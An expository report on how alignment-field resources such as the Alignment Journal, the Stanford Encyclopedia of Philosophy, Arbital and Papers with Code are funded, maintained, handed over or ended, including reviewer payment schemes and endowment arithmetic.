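The founders of the Alignment Journal regard reviewers' attention as the scarcest resource. In a post about the journal's planned features, they expected to pay about $500 to $2,000 for a review and thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable. One possible scheme would pay $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. It would add $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract".

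A reviewer who submits a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early earns $600. An excellent review of the same paper, submitted two weeks early with a reviewer abstract, earns $1,500. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing the 13 papers that Distill published in its busiest year would cost $39,000, which is less than most research organizations pay a full-time editor in a year. Reviews of rejected papers would add to that cost.

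A reviewer abstract is a public summary of one to three paragraphs that accompanies an accepted paper. It describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who is likely to find the paper worthwhile. Shah wrote similar summaries in his newsletter, but a paid specialist would write each reviewer abstract. The reviewer has to read the paper anyway, so writing the summary takes much less extra work than it would for an outsider.

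The founders tested a cheaper version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the reviewer abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, though the founders had worried there would be. First reviews arrived promptly, which the conference deadline could explain just as well as the money. Replies after the conference were slow. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet made the payments or asked the reviewers what they thought of the amounts offered.

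The founders expect that payment may also lead some reviewers to dispute an editor's rating of their work, editors to favor friends, and outsiders to see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept payment, so the journal would let them direct it to a charity.

An alignment journal would also need authors to value peer review. In the discussion of an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one researcher with a few published physics papers recalled only one useful reviewer comment, about a typo. Higher pay might produce better comments, but it could equally attract people who want the money, so the proposed bonus depends on an editor's view of the review's quality.

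Distill's editors had to reject authors they had spent weeks helping. The new journal largely avoids this because it doesn't promise to turn a weak draft into an outstanding article. It will publish "insightful translational and synthesis work" that isn't strictly new, but not surveys without deep synthesis or papers whose only contribution is a benchmark or dataset. It focuses on theory and principled explanations of AI behavior, so a reader who relied on it alone would miss much of the experimental research that filled the Alignment Newsletter.

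The discussion under *An Alignment Journal*, the founders' first announcement, gave April as the earliest date for initial submissions. By the autumn of 2026 the journal was inviting selected papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its boards and budget address several of the problems that stopped earlier projects, but nobody can know yet whether its editors will still be reviewing papers promptly in five years.

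### An encyclopedia that has lasted since 1995

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) has by far the longest record of these arrangements. In 1995 the philosopher John Perry suggested an online dictionary of philosophy. Edward Zalta turned the idea into an encyclopedia whose authors would keep revising their entries. The SEP had 1,000 entries in early 2009 and nearly 1,800 by the summer of 2023, all free to read.

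Each entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is in effect a living review. An expert writes it and remains responsible for it, and specialist editors check the first version and every substantial update. The encyclopedia's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* ask authors to update an entry typically every four to five years, or sooner if important research appears. RealKM (2016), a knowledge management magazine, described the deadline as exactly four years from publication. Authors also have to respond to valid criticism by an agreed date. If they miss it, the editors may archive the entry until somebody revises it.

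The encyclopedia's software tracks who owes work and when it is due, sends occasional reminders and gives the principal editor a summary. At the time of Zalta (2006), a paid staff equivalent to 1.7 full-time people managed 1,004 volunteer authors and 100 volunteer subject editors.

Philosophers have a good reason to do this unpaid work, because it can earn them professional credit. Ithaka S+R (2015), in a case study based on interviews from 2008 and 2009, quoted Susanna Siegel, a Harvard philosopher whose tenure offer letter specifically mentioned her entry. One letter isn't enough to tell how often philosophers get the kind of credit that Distill's editors had hoped for. But the encyclopedia has had no trouble keeping its contributors, who numbered about 2,000 according to Stanford News' *After 20 years, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy thrives on the web* (2015).

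An alignment encyclopedia like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) would be small. The SEP had 1,000 entries in 2009, and revising each one every four years meant about 250 revisions a year. The equivalent of 1.95 full-time staff handled these along with new entries. If each of the roughly 70 research agendas in the Shallow review had an entry that its author revised every year, handling the 70 revisions would take about half a full-time job at the same rate. Finding 70 experts to write the entries would be harder. An entry may help a philosopher at a university get tenure, but a researcher at an AI company has little to gain from writing one and could spend the time on experiments.

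The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has not yet had to replace its founder. In August 2026, 31 years after he started, Zalta was still running it as co-principal editor with Uri Nodelman, who joined in 1998. Nodelman's experience should make a handover much easier than it would have been for the Alignment Newsletter. Still, the encyclopedia has lasted partly because two people stayed for decades. Everyone interviewed for the Ithaka S+R study named Zalta's leadership as a key reason for its success.

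### How the endowment worked out

An endowment is a sum that a project invests so that it can live on the returns. If the project costs C a year and can safely spend a fraction r of the fund each year, it needs:

C / r

In 2003 the SEP's leaders expected annual costs of about $200,000 and an endowment payout of 4.8%, so they set out to raise an endowment of $4.125 million. They wanted to stop depending on grant proposals every two years, which Zalta called "kind of an iffy thing". They also refused to charge readers. University libraries were the obvious group to ask for money, since they already paid for expensive journals and wanted to see whether free publications could survive.

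The plan asked libraries for $3 million and Stanford for the rest. Libraries at universities with a philosophy PhD program would pay $15,000, either at once or over three years, and smaller departments would pay less. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, added $500,000 on the condition that others gave three dollars for each dollar it gave. By the end of 2008, nearly 600 institutions had contributed $1.72 million, an average of about $2,900. Some librarians had refused because they didn't want to pay for something anyone could read for free.

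The fund then stalled. It had reached $3.425 million by the end of 2008, according to NISO's *The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Experience*, a 2010 account of the funding. Few libraries joined after that, perhaps because of the recession, and the gap grew to $1 million. The editors started a membership scheme in which individuals paid $5 to $25 a year for nicely formatted copies of entries. It brought in 5% to 10% of the budget, and Stanford covered the remaining shortfall each year. The endowment was still too small in 2011, according to Ithaka S+R's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy 2011*.

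Stanford was already supporting the encyclopedia in other ways. It invested the money, provided office space and employed both leading editors without asking them to teach. Perry thought a less wealthy university would probably have to fund such a project differently. Having a philosopher as Stanford's provost at the time may also have helped. In 2026 the university's provost and two deans still supported the encyclopedia's operations, alongside the library fund, a company's gift from 2022 and several smaller funds.

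The best-known endowment of this kind has never fully replaced a host institution. The recession also pushed other projects to depend more on their hosts. In *Revenue, Recession, Reliance*, Maron and Loy (2015) revisited 12 digital projects, including the SEP, two years after first studying them and found that they relied more on their host institutions than before.

The same formula gives a rough price for endowing alignment projects, at a payout of 4.8%.

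| Project | Yearly cost | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly digest, 15 hours an issue, 50 issues, $60 an hour (invented wage) | $45,000 | About $940,000 |
| AISafety.info with a skeleton crew | $72,000 | $1.5 million |
| AISafety.info at its usual spending | $144,000 | $3 million |

These sums are large for projects that have struggled to raise $40,000, but they would be small for some of the donors the field expects from AI companies. An endowment would also suit people who become rich suddenly and don't want to assess the same request every year. It would protect a scorecard from its donors' influence even better than several years of funding in advance.

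The fund has to grow with wages, though. If costs rise by 3% a year, a fund that pays out 4.8% has to earn nearly 8%, or it gradually pays for less work. A bad market shrinks the fund faster. Stanford's endowment lost 20% to 30% of its value in the second half of 2008, and salaries made up more than 90% of the SEP's budget, so the editors had little else to cut.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | What prompts an update | Who replaces an editor | Record by October 2026 |
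|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com | Small team | Grants | Timetable and reported errors | Not confirmed | Schedule too new to judge |
| Effective Altruism Wiki | Paid editor and volunteers | Grant | Any user's edit | Not confirmed | One external evaluation, in 2021 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Core research team | Not confirmed | Planned releases | Not confirmed | Four versions from August 2024 to December 2025 |
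| International AI Safety Report | Chair, invited experts and secretariat | UK government, for the secretariat | International summits | Governments behind the report | Two full editions |
| Alignment Journal | Editors and paid reviewers | Philanthropic funds | A submission | Senior editorial board, for its own members | Reviewing by invitation |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Volunteer experts and a small paid staff | Stanford, endowment and members | A deadline every four to five years, or valid criticism | Its editors, for authors of entries | Running since 1995 |

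### Whether institutions are too slow

A four-year revision cycle works for philosophy, where an introduction to Kant's ethics is unlikely to mislead anyone by missing the last two years of articles. Alignment research grows by an estimated rate of roughly 20% a year, so by the time an author revised a four-year-old entry, about half of the papers on its subject would be newer than the entry.

Institutions can set shorter deadlines, but they don't always meet them. MIT's team completed half of its planned updates in 2025. The Alignment Journal's founders hope to eventually publish papers within about a month of submission, which would be extremely fast for a journal. Shah's readers often heard about a paper within weeks of its release, even if it hadn't been submitted anywhere.

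Slow updates and lapses both harm synthesis less than they harm curation, especially if readers can see how old an explanation is. The SEP keeps a fixed copy of every entry each quarter, so readers can check what an older citation referred to.

### Whether they avoid judging anyone

Institutions have reason to avoid offending their funders, and most of these arrangements involve very little judging. MIT's team sorts risks as their sources present them and tries not to add its own interpretation. The SEP tells authors to be neutral, leave out value judgments and not promote their own work. None of the six compares organizations for donors, as Larks did, or grades AI companies, as Stein-Perlman did.

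Fear of funders can't fully explain neutrality rules, because nobody who funds the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has much at stake in its entry on Kant. The rules also make authors easier to replace, because readers lose little when a neutral survey changes authors. If Shah was right that opinions draw readers to a digest, an institution that wants its digest to outlast its editor has a reason to remove some of the opinions that made it popular.

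The Alignment Journal is trying to keep the opinions by spreading them among many reviewers, who may sign their abstracts. But authors who can't get an abstract changed may withdraw their paper, so a reviewer or editor who wants the paper published has some reason to soften a criticism. The journal might also face pressure from AI companies. When a reader asked what would happen if one offered support, a founder replied that the risk of real or apparent bias probably outweighed the value of the money. He was more open to personal donations from current or former employees, though he had not thought much about them.

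People who write government reports can criticize AI companies fairly freely, but the governments that commission the reports may also want those companies to invest in their countries. An independent panel gives the writers some protection. The reports would be easier to trust if readers could see which passages changed during government review, and why.

### Whether they keep weak projects alive

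A newsletter usually ends when its writer loses interest, which at least frees readers and funders to look for something better, but a salaried editor may continue long after the project has stopped being useful. One librarian raised this concern with Zalta, asking why the encyclopedia's editors would maintain its quality if libraries could not cancel a subscription. Zalta pointed to the project's subject editors, its advisory board of Stanford philosophers, and the dean it reported to.

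Those people can notice a decline but may be slow to act on it, because closing a well-known project is embarrassing and keeping it going costs a large university little. Ithaka S+R made the related point that endowments weaken the link between a service and its users.

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Open Letter to Librarians*, Stanford must return the libraries' dues, along with any unspent interest and gains, if the project ever ends. If the project moves to another institution, the money goes with it. These terms give donors some protection if the editors stop, but they don't specify when the editors should stop. The rule about retiring neglected entries may be more useful from day to day, because it lets the editors remove one bad entry without closing the encyclopedia.

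The Alignment Journal's founders have promised to continue only if feedback is positive, and they want the editorial board to judge regularly whether the journal does good. Board members who have given years to a journal may be too lenient when judging whether it should continue. An outside evaluation like the Effective Altruism Wiki's, done before each large renewal, would be a stronger test.

So far, alignment reviews have more often ended too early than continued when they should have stopped. There is similar evidence from the biological databases, since the ones that lapsed had probably not all stopped being useful. A funder who endows many projects might need to worry about weak ones that never end, but this is less of a concern for one deciding whether to pay for a second year of a popular digest.

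## Handing over, archiving and planned endings

Even when nobody will write or pay for another year of a project, its existing work can stay useful. Someone can archive the work, which means keeping a fixed copy online, or hand the project over. A *handover* transfers a project's content, software, name or audience to new maintainers, who can publish new material.

### What can change hands

| What remains | How easily it transfers | What a successor needs |
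|---|---|---|
| Text | Easily | An open license, or the authors' permission |
| Data | Easily, but it soon goes out of date | Files in a common format, and written rules for including and sorting entries |
| Software | The code is easy to copy, but someone has to run and repair it | Documentation and a programmer |
| Web address | In one step, if the owner agrees | The account that controls it |
| Subscriber list | Only with the founder's help | The mailing account, and readers who accept the change |
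| Reputation | Slowly, if at all | A period of joint work with the founder |

A web address is worth keeping because old links lead to it. The forum post *Retrospective* is about a failed alignment startup called AISafety.com. Alignment Ecosystem Development now uses that name for its lists.

Some subscribers might object if a newsletter's founder gave their email addresses to a successor they didn't know. The founder could instead recommend the successor's newsletter in a last issue, but this would lose most of the audience. If half of the roughly 950 people who opened a typical issue of the Alignment Newsletter in 2021 had signed up for a new one (an assumed share), the successor would have started with about 475 readers, a fifth of the 2,443 subscribers.

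Editing alongside the founder before a handover helps the successor's reputation, because readers see the successor's name beside one they already trust. The successor also learns the founder's unwritten ways of making decisions. Both benefits depend on starting while the founder still has the energy to train someone.

### Arbital's move to LessWrong

LessWrong was in decline when *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016) proposed making Arbital the community's main place for discussion. Instead, LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team, while Arbital shut down. The proposal is now a page on LessWrong, with their names and its original date.

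RobertM, a LessWrong developer, and three colleagues announced the import on 20 February 2025. With MIRI's help, the team had moved the pages instead of repairing the failing old site.

Moving the text to LessWrong was probably easier than reproducing the features that Arbital's pages relied on and LessWrong lacked. The team rebuilt several of them, as it explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. One was "lenses", tabs that hold different versions of a page on the same subject. According to a reply under the announcement, someone who could write a much better wiki page usually has to overwrite another person's work, and the earlier author then fights to restore it. With lenses, the newcomer can add a separate version, which moves ahead of the original if more readers like it.

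The team also rebuilt Arbital's custom summaries and its claims, which are statements that readers can mark with a probability. LessWrong had once offered a feature very similar to claims through a service run by another organization, Ought. When Ought shut it down, the LessWrong team could save the existing predictions only in read-only form.

Arbital's guides and prerequisites, which its team had spent months adjusting, now work only on the imported pages. The LessWrong team invited people to fill in unfinished pages but set a higher bar for edits to the best ones, especially those in a single author's voice, so the best pages are closer to an archive than to a wiki.

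The harm done by the gap of more than seven years is hard to measure. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, had put up a copy of Arbital many years earlier. The copy loaded quickly but lacked the probability claims and any way to choose between lenses. On its version of a page about Arbital's discussion plans, the codes for a table of contents and a footnote appear as raw text. Readers who knew about the copy could still read most of the writing, so the gap probably did more harm to people who followed a link to the old site and gave up.

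Nobody could correct or extend Arbital's pages either, and the field's vocabulary changed. In its list of recommended pages, the LessWrong team has to explain that what Yudkowsky called a "context disaster" is now usually called "misgeneralization", meaning that an AI system behaves well in training but not in new situations. Researchers might have chosen their own word even if Arbital had worked perfectly, but someone could have connected the two terms years earlier if the page had still been editable.

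The rescue also took some luck, since few lapsed projects have ties to a site like LessWrong. It had paid programmers, its own wiki and many readers who already admired Yudkowsky's writing.

### What happened to Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free site that linked machine learning papers to their code and ranked models by their results on standard tests. It covered all of machine learning, not alignment in particular, but it shows what can happen when a project's rich host loses interest. Facebook, now Meta, acquired it in December 2019. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) recalls that the acquisition came with assurances that the site would remain a "neutral, open and free resource".

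Meta closed Papers with Code on 24 July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), Meta gave no notice, and users saw error messages while their questions on GitHub went unanswered. CodeSOTA runs a competing replacement, so it has an interest in making the closure look bad, but at least one contributor described a similar experience. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud wrote that he could no longer find datasets he had uploaded and that nobody had notified him.

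The main public explanation came from another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The day after the closure, its chief technology officer announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site, according to a guide by the online course provider Coursera. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's page of trending papers. Arnaud had seen no announcement from either company but said he might have missed one.

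Much of the data from Papers with Code seems to have survived the closure. The site's GitHub page still offers a dataset described as the full data behind the site, along with a tool for extracting results from papers. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a second copy, with result tables and about 300,000 rows linking papers to code. López-Moreno and her colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that the closure destroyed information nobody can fully recover, including old result tables and links to code that third parties had contributed. Some material may be missing, as Arnaud's experience suggests, but nobody seems to have compared the archives with the site as it was on its last day.

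The site's open license lets anyone reuse the data in these copies if they credit the source and share their own version on the same terms. A company called Wizwand built the first version of its replacement for the site on this data. But neither archive includes results published after the closure.

Hugging Face's own replacement for Papers with Code covers less. It ranks only models that are publicly available on Hugging Face, while Papers with Code accepted results for any model. Coursera also notes that the replacement has no explanations of methods and no hierarchy of tasks.

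Ten months after the closure, Niels, a Hugging Face employee, launched a fuller revival under the old name at a different address, which he described in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026). One week after launch, the site had about 3,000 results, and he was gradually adding more. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the rankings, and at launch he was checking the results himself, so the revived site may have a truck factor of one. It also depends on Hugging Face, which agreed in August 2026 to sell itself to the chipmaker Nvidia.

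Perspective API was a free Google service that scored how toxic a piece of text was. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined 241 papers that used or studied the service, and found that results had shifted when Google retrained the model without telling anyone. They argue that research fields should own tools like this instead of borrowing them. Researchers can't archive a model that they could only use through someone else's server, although they can copy a list of papers before its host withdraws.

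Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for tools that a field owns. They think the main obstacle is how little researchers value infrastructure work, not a lack of technical ability. This fits the complaint that explanation and curation earn little credit. An alignment nonprofit could quickly put its database under an open license, but the database would still need someone willing to maintain it.

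### The case for planning an ending

Shah's planned three-month wind-down of the Alignment Newsletter depended on his deciding to stop. A project with a fixed term ends without such a decision. Suppose a digest promises 12 monthly issues and its editor must decide by the ninth whether to offer another year. If the editor is too busy or tired to decide, the digest ends on a date readers already know, and a possible successor has three months to come forward.

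Volunteers in other fields have invented customs for giving up responsibilities. A mailing-list discussion, *Death of open projects and its rituals?*, describes Volunteer Responsibility Amnesty Day, which invites people at each solstice to list their volunteer duties and choose some to give up. It also describes "orphaning" on a fan fiction site, where writers can remove their names from a story but leave it online, so they no longer have to feel responsible for answering comments. A similar option might help a maintainer who feels guilty about an unfinished database.

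QURI, the institute that hosts Longterm Wiki, came close to a planned ending when its leader took an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He had felt constrained by computing budgets and had become more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* lists three tools that will keep running, with security updates and some review of outside contributions but no major changes. QURI will formally end two others, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already been broken for some time before the announcement.

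Showing the date of the last review takes even less work. If 20% of a list's entries go out of date each year, as in the earlier example, a reader who sees that the last review was 18 months ago can expect about 28% of them to be outdated. Without the date, the reader may assume that the list is current.

Public calls for successors have a poor record in alignment. Ozzie Gooen invited anyone to maintain AI Safety Papers, and JJ Hepburn wanted someone to take over AI Safety Support's chat group, but neither is known to have found a replacement. Founders often make these calls when they are already busy or exhausted and have little time to train anyone. Privately asking a capable reader while the project is still running may work better than a public call at the end.

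### When continuity matters more

Fixed terms have drawbacks too. Import AI might have stopped years ago if Jack Clark had promised only 50 issues and was tired when he had to decide whether to continue. Each new project also has to find its own readers, and donors would have been unlikely to endow a philosophy encyclopedia that planned to close after five years.

Renewable terms avoid some of this, because an editor who still enjoys the work can announce another year. They suit a digest or an annual review particularly well, since each issue is complete in itself. Other people build on a database, so its maintainers should give longer notice and publish a full copy of the data before anyone needs it.

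Projects can also protect continuity by giving so many people access that no single departure matters. Jazzband, a collective of Python programmers, let every member change the projects it maintained. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, said it closed because a flood of AI-generated contributions to GitHub had made open membership unsafe, and that only one in ten such contributions met project standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). An alignment wiki could face the same problem, so sharing passwords among three trusted people would be safer than opening editing to everyone.

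### Which handovers have worked

Distill's editors preferred to preserve the journal rather than find successors. They had concluded that its way of working burned people out, so new editors would have inherited the problem. A weaker team could also have damaged the journal's name, which its authors had worked hard to be associated with. The drawback was that nobody continued the journal. People can also overlook preserved articles, as the newcomer who built a database with Claude overlooked Distill's.

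Zach Stein-Perlman left open whether someone else would take over AI Lab Watch, and nobody is known to have tried. A successor could reuse his published criteria for judging AI companies, but would have to redo the research behind every grade and persuade readers to trust a new judge.

Parts of a project can be easier to hand over than the whole. Georg Arndt, for example, took over publishing the Alignment Newsletter, but no alignment digest among the ten lapsed projects is known to have replaced its main editor.

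LessWrong itself is a clearer success. Yudkowsky had turned mainly to fiction around 2013, and by 2015 the forum had only a fraction of its former activity. The team behind the 2017 relaunch worked on it full-time, kept the name and moved the old posts into the new software. Early users of the new site reported broken links, missing images and comments that had disappeared. A forum is also easier to hand over than a digest because its users write the posts, so the new team had to give them a site worth using but didn't have to write in Yudkowsky's place.

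The Shallow review of AI safety may become the first good example of a survey being handed over. Gavin Leech, who ran the first three editions, has left the next to "Stephen and the crew". If this is Stephen McAleese, the first author of the 2024 edition, the new editor has already produced the review once. He also has a published method and money from Leech, and he doesn't have to win readers over to his own opinions because the review doesn't grade research.
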